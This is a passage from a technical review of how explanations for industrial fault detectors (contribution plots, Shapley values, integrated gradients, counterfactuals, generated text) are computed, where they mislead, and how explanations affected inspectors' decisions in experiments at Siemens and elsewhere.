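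For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (2026), Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon about models that predict product quality from process data. The two engineers who keep production running wanted to know what was wrong and where to look, and they wanted the system to recognise maintenance work and product changes. The two who develop new processes asked how confident the model was and what would happen if they changed a setting. None of the four asked for feature-importance scores, but the interviews lasted only 15 minutes and included no prototype, so the engineers had little reason to mention a specific technique.

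Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, asked about a planned system at the plastics manufacturer REHAU that would recommend settings for an extruder, a machine that melts plastic and presses it into shape. They conducted a pilot interview with the director responsible for factory automation, then four main interviews. These indicated that process engineers would be the most demanding users. They would want detailed explanations of everything that went wrong and would study the whole model for ways to improve the process. Production managers would care more about overall performance. The two data specialists would accept a black box if it performed substantially better and passed rigorous statistical tests.

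The interviewees recommended giving machine operators two or three sentences of text on request, perhaps with pictures. Two interviewees, both former operators who had moved into engineering or management, said that graphs and dashboards were not useful to operators. Such second-hand accounts can be wrong. The director, for example, had expected that only data scientists would want to analyse the full model, but the later interviews showed that process engineers would too. Operators at Boxberg and in the Swedish pulp mills, who spoke for themselves, found graphs useful, but those graphs showed plant signals. A graph of how a model chose an extruder setting may well be less helpful.

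The follow-up, *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026), surveyed all 11 production planners on a manufacturer's German team about software that would propose production schedules. When asked how they wanted to receive explanations, with more than one choice allowed, eight chose tables, five chose bullet points and only two chose graphs. Planners work with schedules all day, so their preference for tables may not carry over to vibration analysts. Their situation is closer to that of a maintenance planner fitting a repair into a production plan. Eight wanted to know why a proposed schedule that broke a rule was still worth choosing, and a maintenance planner would need the same information about a repair that delayed an order.

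Six of the 11 planners would not trust a schedule revised after a late delivery without additional information, and eight would not trust the daily plan without it. None would rely on the software's past record alone. The Infineon engineers put more weight on results and wanted to see a system perform well alongside existing procedures. The planners' wishes were also hard to reconcile. Nine wanted the explanation of how the software had searched for a schedule to be no longer than a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at something on the screen, but eight asked for a detailed description of the algorithms.

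Mević and Krivić conclude from such differences that each role should have its own interface. At REHAU, a supervisor who had once been an operator said that if explanations were tailored to individual operators, team leaders and process engineers who came to help would find an unfamiliar display. A similar problem could arise when an operator calls a maintenance engineer about an alarm and they see different explanations of it. Giving both the same evidence, with more detail available to the engineer, would avoid this.

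## How explanations are computed and where they mislead

The software that produces explanations usually has access only to the readings, the detector and perhaps an archive of past events. The main types of explanation need different inputs and answer different questions.

| Explanation | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error shares | The model's error for each sensor | Which readings did the model rebuild worst? |
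| Shapley values | The detector, and stand-in values for absent signals | How much does each signal add to the score, on average? |
| Integrated gradients | A neural network and a baseline reading | How much does each signal add on the way from the baseline to now? |
| Expected-signal comparison | The model's expected value for a sensor | How far is this sensor from where the model puts it? |
| Counterfactual | The detector, and a rule for what counts as a small change | What change in the readings would have cancelled the alarm? |
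| Similar cases | An archive and a measure of similarity | When did the plant last look like this? |
| Generated text | Any of the above, plus a language model | Whatever the prompt asks |

### Shares of the reconstruction error

The explanation that needs the least computation reuses the errors that an autoencoder already produces. Suppose a pump has three sensors, and engineers have divided each error by its usual size so that degrees and bars are comparable. The scaled errors are 4 for bearing temperature, −2 for pressure and 1 for motor current. Their squares are 16, 4 and 1, which add up to 21, so the signal contributions are 76%, 19% and 5%. Squaring removes the signs, so these shares don't show that the pressure was lower than expected.

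The scaling matters because some sensors have larger errors than others even when nothing is wrong. Alcala and Qin (*Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, 2008) point out that a faulty sensor whose contributions are normally small may not reach the top of the chart unless the fault is very large. To account for such differences, Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (*Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, 2000) compare each contribution with a limit calculated from normal operation.

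Detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance are harder to explain this way because their scores include products of different sensors' errors. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, note that there is no unique way to split such a score among the sensors. One common way can give a sensor a negative contribution.

### How a healthy sensor gets the blame

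Suppose three temperature sensors normally rise and fall together, and one of them starts to read 6 units too high. The other two are exactly where they should be, so the deviations from normal are (6, 0, 0). A simple model of sensors that move together is principal component analysis (PCA), a linear relative of the autoencoder. Here it compresses the three deviations into their average, which is 2, and rebuilds each of them as 2:

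$$(6,0,0)-(2,2,2)=(4,-2,-2)$$

The squared errors are 16, 4 and 4, which add up to a score of 24. The two healthy sensors account for a third of that score, as the chart correctly shows. The model had to fit all three sensors with one number, so the faulty reading pulled the healthy sensors' rebuilt values away from their true values.

Process-monitoring researchers call this smearing, and Van den Kerkhof and colleagues credit Westerhuis and colleagues with first reporting it. Westerhuis and colleagues built a PCA model from 45 normal batches of an industrial process, using three highly correlated variables: a jacket temperature, a coil temperature and a supply pressure. They then simulated a batch in which the jacket temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through while the coil temperature stayed on target. The coil temperature still showed an error, and errors also appeared in the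 half of the batch before the jump. Calculating the errors as they would have appeared during the batch removed the ones before the jump, but not the coil temperature's error. They also warn that the model stops being valid once the first large errors appear, so the start of an alarm is a better guide than the readings an hour later.

Smearing tends to be worse between sensors that are strongly correlated in the training data, according to Van den Kerkhof and colleagues. This is a problem because correlated sensors are the main reason to use such a model.

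The faulty sensor can even have the smallest contribution. Suppose the deviations of three flow meters normally satisfy $2a+2b+c=0$, and the third meter reads 9 too high. The model restores the balance with the smallest total squared adjustment, which changes all three readings and gives errors of 2, 2 and 1. The squares are 4, 4 and 1, so the faulty meter has 11% of the total and each healthy one has 44%. Alcala and Qin prove that with ordinary contributions, a healthy sensor can outrank the only faulty one no matter how large the fault is.

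### Reconstruction-based contributions

Their partial remedy is to calculate how far the score would fall if somebody corrected one sensor's reading as well as possible. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, show that this reconstruction-based contribution (RBC) is the ordinary contribution divided by a constant for each sensor:

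$$\text{RBC}_i=\frac{e_i^2}{c_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the sensor's error and $c_i$ is the fraction of a fault in sensor $i$ that shows up in its own error. In the temperature example, a fault of 6 left an error of 4, so $c_i$ is 2/3 for all three sensors and the contributions are 24, 6 and 6. Lowering the faulty sensor's reading by 6 would bring the score from 24 to zero. The best correction to a healthy sensor's reading, raising it by 3, would bring the score down only to 18.

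Reconstruction-based contributions still assign some of the fault to healthy sensors, in the same proportion as before. Unlike ordinary contributions, though, they never rank a healthy sensor above the faulty one when only one sensor is faulty and the fault is large enough to swamp normal variation. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults of varying size in a process with six sensors. When the squared error raised the alarm, reconstruction-based contributions picked the right sensor 90.9% of the time and ordinary ones 78.3%.

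The guarantee allows ties. For the flow meters, the constants are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and all three contributions come to 9. A tie is better than blaming a healthy meter, because a single balance can show that one of the readings is wrong but not which one.

It also fails when two sensors go wrong together. If two of the three temperature sensors read 6 too high, the average is 4 too high and the errors are 2, 2 and −4. The healthy sensor accounts for two thirds of the squared error, and its reconstruction-based contribution is 24, against 6 for each faulty one. It looks faulty because its reading differs from the other two. This could happen if, for example, the two faulty sensors share a damaged cable.

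Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found much the same in a simulation with two faulty sensors. Ordinary contributions to the squared error identified the faulty pair in at most 7% of cases, while each sensor's distance from its own average did considerably better. They advise engineers to use the combined model to raise the alarm and each sensor's distance from its average to locate the fault, unless the model's components have a clear physical meaning. This suits a steady process, but in a plant that changes load every few hours, that distance may mostly reflect the load.

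Waiting for more readings before naming a faulty sensor can also help. Cartocci and colleagues monitored 18 aircraft sensors ten times a second. At each reading, the top-ranked sensor gained 0.01 points and every other sensor lost 0.005, and they named a sensor as faulty only when its score reached 0.2. This takes at least twenty readings, or two seconds, and prevents many brief misattributions. Waiting does not help if the same healthy sensor ranks first every time.

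Nonlinear models such as autoencoders add another complication, because their $c_i$ is not constant. *ABIGX* (2023) argues that most extensions of these methods to nonlinear models still treat the sensors one at a time and take too little account of the connections between them.

### Expected-signal comparisons

An expected-signal comparison plots the same errors over time with their signs and units, so it is easier to check against other evidence. Westerhuis and colleagues recommend plotting a suspect signal next to its normal course to confirm the contribution chart, partly because the plot shows whether the change was a slow drift or a sudden step.

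But the expected line can be wrong. An autoencoder receives the suspect reading as one of its inputs, so a faulty reading shifts its own expected value towards the fault. In the temperature example, the true gap is 6, but the chart would show 4. The charts for the healthy sensors would show their readings 2 units below their expected values.

A model that predicts each sensor only from the others avoids the first error but makes the second worse. It would predict 0 for the faulty sensor and show the full gap of 6. For each healthy sensor, it would average one faulty and one healthy reading, predict 3 and show a gap of −3. An operator who opens only a healthy sensor's chart would see convincing but false evidence of a fault. Putting all three charts side by side makes the faulty sensor easier to spot, as long as only one is faulty.

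### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a fault detector, the players are signals and the winnings are the anomaly score. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the detector has the real readings only for the signals in the set $S$, with stand-in values for the rest, minus the score with stand-ins for everything. With $n$ signals in the full set $N$, signal $i$ receives

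$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what signal $i$ adds when it joins the signals in $S$. The fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which the signals could join.

Suppose a detector uses two signals, temperature and pressure, with $v(T)=2$, $v(P)=1$ and $v(T,P)=6$. Temperature adds 2 if it joins first and 6 − 1 = 5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. Pressure adds 1 if it joins first and 6 − 2 = 4 if it joins second, so its value is 2.5. The two values add up to the full score of 6. The signals account for only 3 points on their own, and the other 3 come from their unusual combination, which the formula splits equally between them. If the alarm threshold were 4, neither signal would have raised an alarm alone. A chart showing only 3.5 and 2.5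 doesn't show the effect of the combination, so a technician might look for two separate problems.

Forty signals can form about 1.1 trillion sets, so software approximates the Shapley values, most often with a family of methods called SHAP. Choosing stand-in values for the signals left out of a set is harder. If the software draws each one independently from past data, it can create states that the plant never enters, such as a pump drawing full current with no flow. The detector gives such states high scores, so the Shapley values partly describe how it scores impossible readings.

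*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) shows how to use stand-ins that fit the known signals when the detector is a PCA model. The test data were car specifications, such as weight and engine size, with one of 11 values altered at a time. The largest raw reconstruction error identified the altered value in 31.6% of 957 trials, and the largest Shapley value identified it in 48.4%. This is a clear improvement, but the largest Shapley value was still for the wrong specification in more than half the trials, and car specifications only loosely resemble plant data.

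SHAP can also help trace smearing. The method in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) selects the signals with the largest errors, then calculates which inputs most affected the rebuilt value of each. In the temperature example, a healthy sensor has an error of −2 because the model rebuilt its reading as 2 instead of 0, and all of that 2 came from the faulty sensor. The second step would therefore lead back to the faulty sensor. Takeishi cautions that this method assumes the signals are independent, which is rarely true in a plant.

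### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients suits neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the readings. The software starts from a baseline reading $x'$ and moves in small steps to the current reading $x$. At each step it records how sensitive the output $F$ is to each signal, then averages these sensitivities and multiplies them by the signal's total change:

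$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+a(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The results add up to the difference between the current output and the output at the baseline, so they depend on which baseline is chosen.

This causes trouble in plants with several operating modes. Suppose a bearing normally runs at 51 degrees at half load and 71 at full load, and the plant spends equal time at each. An engineer who uses the average as the baseline sets it at 61. If the bearing then reaches 61 degrees at half load, it is 10 degrees too hot, but $x_i-x'_i$ is zero and so is the temperature's contribution. At full load, a healthy bearing is 10 degrees above the baseline, so its temperature may get a large contribution. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the explanation compares the bearing with a state that the plant hardly ever occupies.

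A better baseline is a normal period that resembles the present one. Mishra, Patil and colleagues tested this in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), using recordings from a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators and 41 staged attacks. Their five detectors were good at finding attacks, with AUROCs between 95% and 99%. For one detector, they checked what share of the signals behind each attack appeared among the top three in the explanation. With KernelSHAP, a standard version of SHAP, the top three included 5.5% of those signals, while three signals picked at random out of 51 would include about 5.9%.

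When Mishra and colleagues replaced each signal with its values from the three most similar normal periods, the figure rose to 53.7%. The baseline may not account for all of the difference, because ShaTS, another Shapley method designed for time series, reached 39.3%. They also measured whether the explanations found the cause of the attack, not whether they described the detector accurately, so KernelSHAP's poor result doesn't prove that it was unfaithful to the detector. But it was useless to an operator looking for the cause, and the detectors' accuracy didn't indicate this.

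### When two methods disagree

Two methods can give different answers without either having made a mistake. Take the score

$$F=2t+p+3t^2p$$

where $t$ and $p$ measure how far temperature and pressure have moved from normal (0) to their current readings (1). This reproduces the earlier values: 2 for temperature alone, 1 for pressure alone and 6 for both, so the Shapley values are again 3.5 and 2.5. Integrated gradients gives 4 and 2. Shapley values use only the scores with each signal fully on or off, while integrated gradients also takes account of the states in between.

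The order stays the same here, but it may change in larger models. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 control settings. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise the plant's predefined faults and averaged the contributions over the first 100 samples after each fault began.

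SHAP and integrated gradients usually agreed. For fault 11, in which the temperature of the reactor's incoming cooling water varies, both gave the highest scores to the reactor temperature and the cooling-water valve. They disagreed on fault 8, in which the feed composition varies. SHAP ranked the compressor's power first and the temperature of the separator's cooling water second. Integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water temperature first and its cooling valve second, and gave the compressor no more weight than dozens of minor signals. The network recognised both faults with 99% accuracy, so this did not indicate which explanation to believe.

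Gravanis and colleagues think SHAP may be more informative because the signals it highlighted for fault 8 had moved further from normal and were, in their judgement, closer to the cause. That is a sensible reason for an engineer to prefer SHAP, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A network's output can depend on a signal that has barely moved rather than one that has moved a long way. The researchers did not test whether changing the highlighted signals changed the network's output, so their comparison cannot show which method described the network better.

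A plant that runs both methods could treat disagreement between them as a reason to look at more evidence. The methods can also agree and both be wrong if they use the same unsuitable baseline.

### Correlation, control loops and causes nobody measures

Fault 11 also shows that two methods can give similar explanations without identifying the cause. None of the 53 signals measures the temperature of the incoming cooling water, which caused the fault, so any method could only highlight its effects. The two methods did lead to the right part of the plant, but a technician who took the ranking as a diagnosis might dismantle the cooling valve, which was only responding to the disturbance.

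Control loops often move the symptoms of a fault to healthy equipment. Suppose deposits build up in a reactor's heat exchanger, and the controller opens the cooling valve from 40% to 70% to keep the reactor at its temperature setpoint. The reactor temperature, which matters most to the process, looks normal, while the valve position looks abnormal even though the valve is healthy. An explanation based on the size of deviations will point to the valve for as long as the controller can hold the temperature.

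Correlated signals can also make a ranking unstable. If the valve position and a downstream pressure always change together, a classifier can use either one to recognise the fault, and chance during training may determine which one it uses. An engineer could retrain the model on the same data and get the same accuracy but a different top-ranked signal.

Building some of the plant's structure into the model can help. Niggemann (2026), in *LaplaceDiag*, separates a sensor forecast into two parts:

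$$\hat{Y}=b(h)+GU$$

The first part, $b(h)$, is a neural network's prediction from recent history $h$. In the second part, $U$ contains the commands to pumps or valves, and the matrix $G$ describes how strongly each command affects each sensor. During operation, the method keeps the first part fixed, estimates $G$ again from recent readings and compares the new estimate with the healthy value. If commands to one pump have less effect than before, that pump or something connected to it may be faulty.

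Niggemann tested this on simulated recordings of two pumps and three tank-level sensors, in which one pump lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness. Twenty minutes after the fault began, the method identified only the faulty pump in 113 of 120 recordings. An ordinary neural network of about the same size, combined with a standard way of matching errors to pumps, did so in 57 and flagged both pumps as possibly faulty in the other 63.

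Those recordings were made without feedback control, and the two pump commands varied independently, so their effects were easy to separate. Niggemann warns that in a plant with feedback, the controller's reactions can bias the estimates. If a valve hardly moves, the data also vary too little for the method to use, and it is meant to return "not determined". Even a correct result does not show whether the pump is damaged or the pipe after it is partly blocked.

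### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the readings that would have prevented the alarm. In the example of three temperature sensors with one fault, the score was 24. If the threshold is 6, the alarm could be prevented by lowering the faulty sensor by 3, or by lowering it by 2 and raising each healthy sensor by 1. The first change is smaller by total adjustment (3 against 4), but the second is smaller by straight-line distance (about 2.4 against 3). The software's definition of "small" therefore determines whether healthy sensors appear in the explanation.

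The district-heating study used ARCANA, a method for autoencoders that favours changing few sensors. For a reading $x$, it looks for a corrected reading $x_{\text{corr}}$ that minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac12\,\lVert x_{\text{corr}}-\text{AE}(x_{\text{corr}})\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert x_{\text{corr}}-x\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the autoencoder can rebuild the corrected reading well, and the second adds up the corrections. With $\alpha=0.2$, the best solution for the three temperature sensors lowers the faulty sensor's reading by about 5.6 and leaves the healthy ones unchanged, so the smearing disappears. But with $\alpha=0.8$, the value in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, the best solution for this small example would be to correct nothing.

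ARCANA assumes that a fault disturbs only a few signals. If two of the three sensors read 6 too high, raising the healthy one by 6 takes half as much total correction as lowering both faulty ones by 6, so the method would identify the healthy one as faulty. The assumption also fails when a process fault spreads through the plant.

People can also mistake a counterfactual for advice. "The alarm would not have sounded if the bearing had read 3 degrees lower" describes how the detector behaves. An operator who increases the cooling until the alarm clears may hide a drifting thermometer instead of fixing it.

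### Similar cases

To find similar cases, software measures the distance between the current readings and those in an archive. The usual mistake is to compare raw readings. Suppose a mill is running at 800 kilowatts with a bearing 6 degrees above its expected temperature. The archive contains a healthy hour at 805 kilowatts and a bearing fault at 760 kilowatts with the same 6-degree excess. The raw distance is about 8 to the healthy hour and 40 to the fault, so the software retrieves the healthy hour. Comparing scaled errors would put the bearing fault first.

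A similar past case explains the detector only if the software measures similarity the way the detector does, for instance by comparing the autoencoder's compressed form of each case. Otherwise, the search is a useful way to look through the records, but it doesn't explain why the detector raised the alarm. This may not matter to operators, but it should matter to an engineer looking for a flaw in the model.

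A drifting thermometer can look like a hot bearing, so five past cases of worn bearings do not rule out a bad thermometer today. If nobody recorded past thermometer faults because they were quick to fix, the archive will make bearing wear look more likely than it is.

### Text written by language models

A language model can turn a table of contributions into a sentence. Its input is normally limited to what the software puts in the prompt, so it has no access to the detector's calculation. Given the pump's contributions of 76%, 19% and 5%, it might write, "Insufficient lubrication is increasing friction in the bearing, which is raising its temperature." This is a plausible explanation for a hot bearing, but the three percentages contain no information about lubrication.

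The sentence is dangerous because it states a calculated result and a guess with the same confidence, whereas a bar chart at least looks incomplete. Checking the text means tracing each statement to a number, a maintenance record or a procedure. In the example, "bearing temperature contributed most" would pass, but "insufficient lubrication" would not unless the prompt included an overdue greasing record.

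Engineers can also test whether the text depends on the explanation. If they swap the contributions of bearing temperature and motor current and the model still writes about lubrication, it is relying on what usually goes wrong with pumps. A fixed template with blanks for the signal and the size and direction of its deviation would be duller, but it could not invent a mechanism for the fault.

### Testing an explanation by changing the readings

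A perturbation test checks faithfulness directly. Changing a signal that the explanation ranks as important should alter the detector's output more than changing a low-ranked one. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on crimping, in which a machine presses a metal terminal onto a stripped wire.

Hofmann and colleagues made 1,617 crimps, some with missing wire strands or with insulation caught in the joint. A sensor recorded the force during each crimp as a curve of 500 points. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify each curve as a good crimp or one of the two defects. It correctly classified 95.9% of 324 test curves. They then used SHAP to calculate how much each point contributed to the model's output, and averaged the contributions over each of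 the four phases of a crimp: centring the terminal, rolling in its sides, compression and springback.

For missing strands, rolling in had the highest average SHAP value, at 0.0020 per point against 0.0017 for compression. Two process experts each gave compression the top rating of 3, because fewer strands take less force to compress, while one rated rolling in 0 and the other rated it 1. Much of the disagreement between the SHAP ranking and the experts comes from the averaging. Compression covers 195 points and rolling in only 75, so adding up the SHAP values instead puts compression first, at about 0.33 against 0.15.

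For the perturbation test, the researchers blanked out or removed one, two or three phases at a time and trained a new model on each altered dataset, 42 in all. Accuracy fell to 86.1% without compression but stayed between 94.8% and 95.4% when they left out any other single phase. This supports the finding that compression matters most overall, but it can't confirm the ranking for missing strands because the researchers measured accuracy across all three classes.

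Hofmann and colleagues retrained the model each time because a model that was never trained on a stretch of zeros may treat it as a defect, and the test would then measure the model's reaction to the zeros. With retraining, however, the test shows which parts of the curve contain information that some model can use, and the original model may have relied on other parts. If two phases contain the same information, a retrained model can use one when the other is removed, so neither will seem important. That may be why removing the rolling-in phase lowered performance by only half a percentage point.

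An alternative is to keep the original model and replace a signal with values from a similar normal period, which avoids both the zeros and the retraining. This still checks the explanation only against the detector, not against the actual fault. In the earlier example, two temperature sensors both read 6 too high, and the explanation attributed most of the score to the healthy third sensor. Raising the healthy sensor's reading by 6 makes all three agree, and the score drops from 24 to zero. The explanation therefore passes the perturbation test, even though a technician who followed it would replace the only working sensor.

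Testing whether an explanation identifies the plant's fault requires cases with a known cause, such as the staged attacks on the water-treatment testbed or crew-confirmed repairs. Expert ratings are a weaker substitute. For caught insulation, both crimping experts considered rolling in important and gave springback and centring no weight. The example display highlighted compression first, followed by springback and centring, yet Hofmann and colleagues describe this as overall agreement.

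### Models that people can read

Another approach is to use a model simple enough that its calculation is the explanation, which avoids problems with baselines, stand-in values and faithfulness. Existing crimp monitors, for example, compare three areas under the force curve with fixed limits, so an operator can see which area is outside its limit. Hofmann and colleagues object that people have to set and readjust the limits by hand, that small variations cause false alarms, and that three areas can miss subtle defects.

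Whether readable models are less accurate, as advocates of black boxes usually argue, depends on the task. In the crimping study, models that used only the compression phase scored 90.4% to 91.7%, so simplifying the input lowered the score by four to six percentage points. But these models were still random forests, and the study did not test a truly readable model on the same curves. On new bearings, the older method that Vieira and colleagues tested did better than a neural network. Niggemann's partly readable model was better at finding the faulty pump than a black box of the same size.

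Decision trees and linear formulas are not always easy to read. A person can follow a decision tree with three questions, but not the crimping model's 150 trees, each up to 20 levels deep. A linear formula with forty correlated signals is also hard to interpret, even though every weight is visible.

A readable model does not prevent smearing either. The model in the example of the three temperature sensors is simple enough to work through on paper, yet it still attributes a third of the squared error to the healthy sensors.

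A plant can measure how much less accurate a readable model is than a black box by testing both on the same recordings, from equipment that neither was trained on. A small lead for the black box may mean very little, since one percentage point on a test set of 324 curves is a difference of about three crimps.

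## Experiments with factory inspectors

An accurate explanation of a fault detector may still leave people's decisions unchanged or make them worse. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers have to show some people the detector's output alone and others the same output with the explanation, then compare their decisions. Visual inspection suits such experiments because each decision takes seconds and researchers can know in advance which products are defective.

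### What counts as a better decision

Many studies ask people whether they like an explanation, trust the detector or feel that they understand it. Those answers can't be checked against the true state of the product. Tests of understanding, such as asking people to predict the detector's next output, can be scored, but only against what the detector does. Only measures of appropriate reliance compare each decision with the true state of the product, to see whether the person followed the detector when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

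Measuring reliance takes two numbers: the share of correct predictions that inspectors follow and the share of wrong ones they overrule. An inspector who accepts every prediction gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second. If an explanation only makes inspectors more likely to accept any prediction, the first number rises and the second falls. Whether the plant benefits then depends on how often the detector is right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

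*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) measured only trust and understanding. In the study, 128 people recruited online saw seven charts and heatmaps that explain a model's output, with and without text written by a language model. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the prediction by 0.26. The largest gain in understanding, 0.53 points, was for a heatmap of a circuit board taken from the Siemens experiment described below. But the text beside that heatmap also mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which would itself give people a reason to trust it.

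Participants did not have to decide whether the board was defective, so the study did not test whether the extra trust would improve or worsen their decisions. Truss and colleagues recommend adding error-detection tasks and measures of reliance, especially where mistakes are serious.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to judging reliance by its outcome. A person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, yet under the usual definition this counts as overreliance whenever the system is wrong. They prefer to ask whether people follow whichever of the two is more likely to be right, or to measure how accurate the person and the system are together. An inspection experiment can report accuracy alongside reliance, and over hundreds of products, one unlucky outcome has little effect on the results.

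### One shift at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran an experiment of this kind at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. All 56 available workers from one shift took part. The researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every product, which left 48 with an average of 13.8 years' experience. (Including the excluded workers did not change the conclusions.)

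Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject the same 200 photos of circuit boards, which makes 9,600 judgments in all. In 28 of the photos, a component was missing, wrong or faulty. The detector compared each photo with photos of faultless boards and gave it a quality score from 0 to 100; scores below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap that coloured the regions that differed most from a faultless board. Both groups also had a photo of a faultless board for reference, as they do in their normal work. The workers knew that the detector could make mistakes but not how often.

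In a second experiment from the same paper, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The table shows the average results of both experiments.

| | Workers, score alone | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score alone | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
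| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the detector alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective ones rejected, so guessing gives 50%. The workers' gain of 7.7 percentage points has a standard error of 2.2, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 3 and 12 points. The heatmap did not slow them down, as both groups took about five seconds per photo.

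The average worker with the score alone missed about five of the 28 defective boards and rejected about eight of the 172 good ones. The average worker with the heatmap missed about two defective boards and rejected fewer than one good one.

The detector made only five mistakes on the 200 photos, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. The rates for overruling wrong predictions are therefore based on five photos per worker, and the rise from 86.4% to 96.9% amounts to about half a photo each. Workers with the score alone overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions, while workers with the heatmap overruled about three. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions.

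Staff at Tapestry, the fashion company, had more often overruled the algorithm they understood than the one they didn't. The heatmap instead led workers to overrule the detector less often, perhaps because a worker who doubted the score could compare the marked component with the reference photo, without guessing what the detector had missed.

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the detector alone, while 73.1% of those with the heatmap did better than it. The experiment had no group working without the detector, so it cannot show whether the score alone helped or hindered workers. Defects appeared in 14% of the photos, which is more than on a normal production line, and people may search less carefully when they rarely find any.

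### Laypeople and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit to experts comparing the heatmap with what they know about the product. But when they repeated the circuit-board task with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had no such knowledge, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects found by 11.3 points, close to the factory workers' gains of 7.7 and 11.0. This replication makes the result more credible but weakens their explanation for it. The heatmap shows where a defect might be, which the score does not, so much of the benefit may have come from knowing where to look. If so, an arrow drawn by a colleague might have worked as well.

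The radiologists' results look more like a general increase in agreement with the detector. With heatmaps, they followed more of its correct predictions but overruled fewer of its wrong ones. The drop in overruling, from 57.7% to 50.8%, is again based on five images per person, and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it, so it may be chance. There is no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the detector's mistakes. Their balanced accuracy still rose because the detector was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, and agreeing with it more often reduced false alarms, although they found no more lesions than without heatmaps.

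The difference may arise because a marked patch of lung is harder to judge than a marked component. A missing component is obvious next to a photo of a complete board, but a radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspected lesion.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

The Siemens results average over all the heatmaps, good and bad. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) separates good explanations from bad ones. In two laboratory experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool, participants looked for a small defect in photos of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars, with five seconds per photo. Before each photo, they saw a message stating whether the detector had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked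 the supposed fault.

The researchers used an imaginary detector, writing its predictions and placing the boxes by hand, which let them control how often each kind of mistake occurred. The detector's output was entirely correct in 70% of the photos. The other 30% were split equally among missed faults, false alarms and misplaced boxes, where the detector was right that the mould was faulty but the box marked an intact bar. The second experiment used only the fault that was hardest to see. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

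| | Experiment 1, no box | Experiment 1, box | Experiment 2, no box | Experiment 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, box in the right place | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault that the detector missed | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| No fault and no alarm | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

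No box appeared when the detector labeled the chocolate okay, so the "box" columns for those rows show what people did when they knew the system could display one. Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. In the harder experiment, correct boxes almost eliminated errors, while misplaced boxes nearly doubled them.

Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was in the wrong place, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of the photos with a misplaced box and 75% of those without a box. Many seem to have looked at the box, seen an intact bar and concluded that the detector was wrong, although its prediction was correct. Blind trust does not explain these errors, because anyone who had accepted its predictions without looking would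 have been right every time.

When the detector correctly raised an alarm but put the box in the wrong place, people made about as many errors as when it missed the fault altogether. Individuals varied widely, though, and most searched at least part of the mould before deciding.

### Why the results differ

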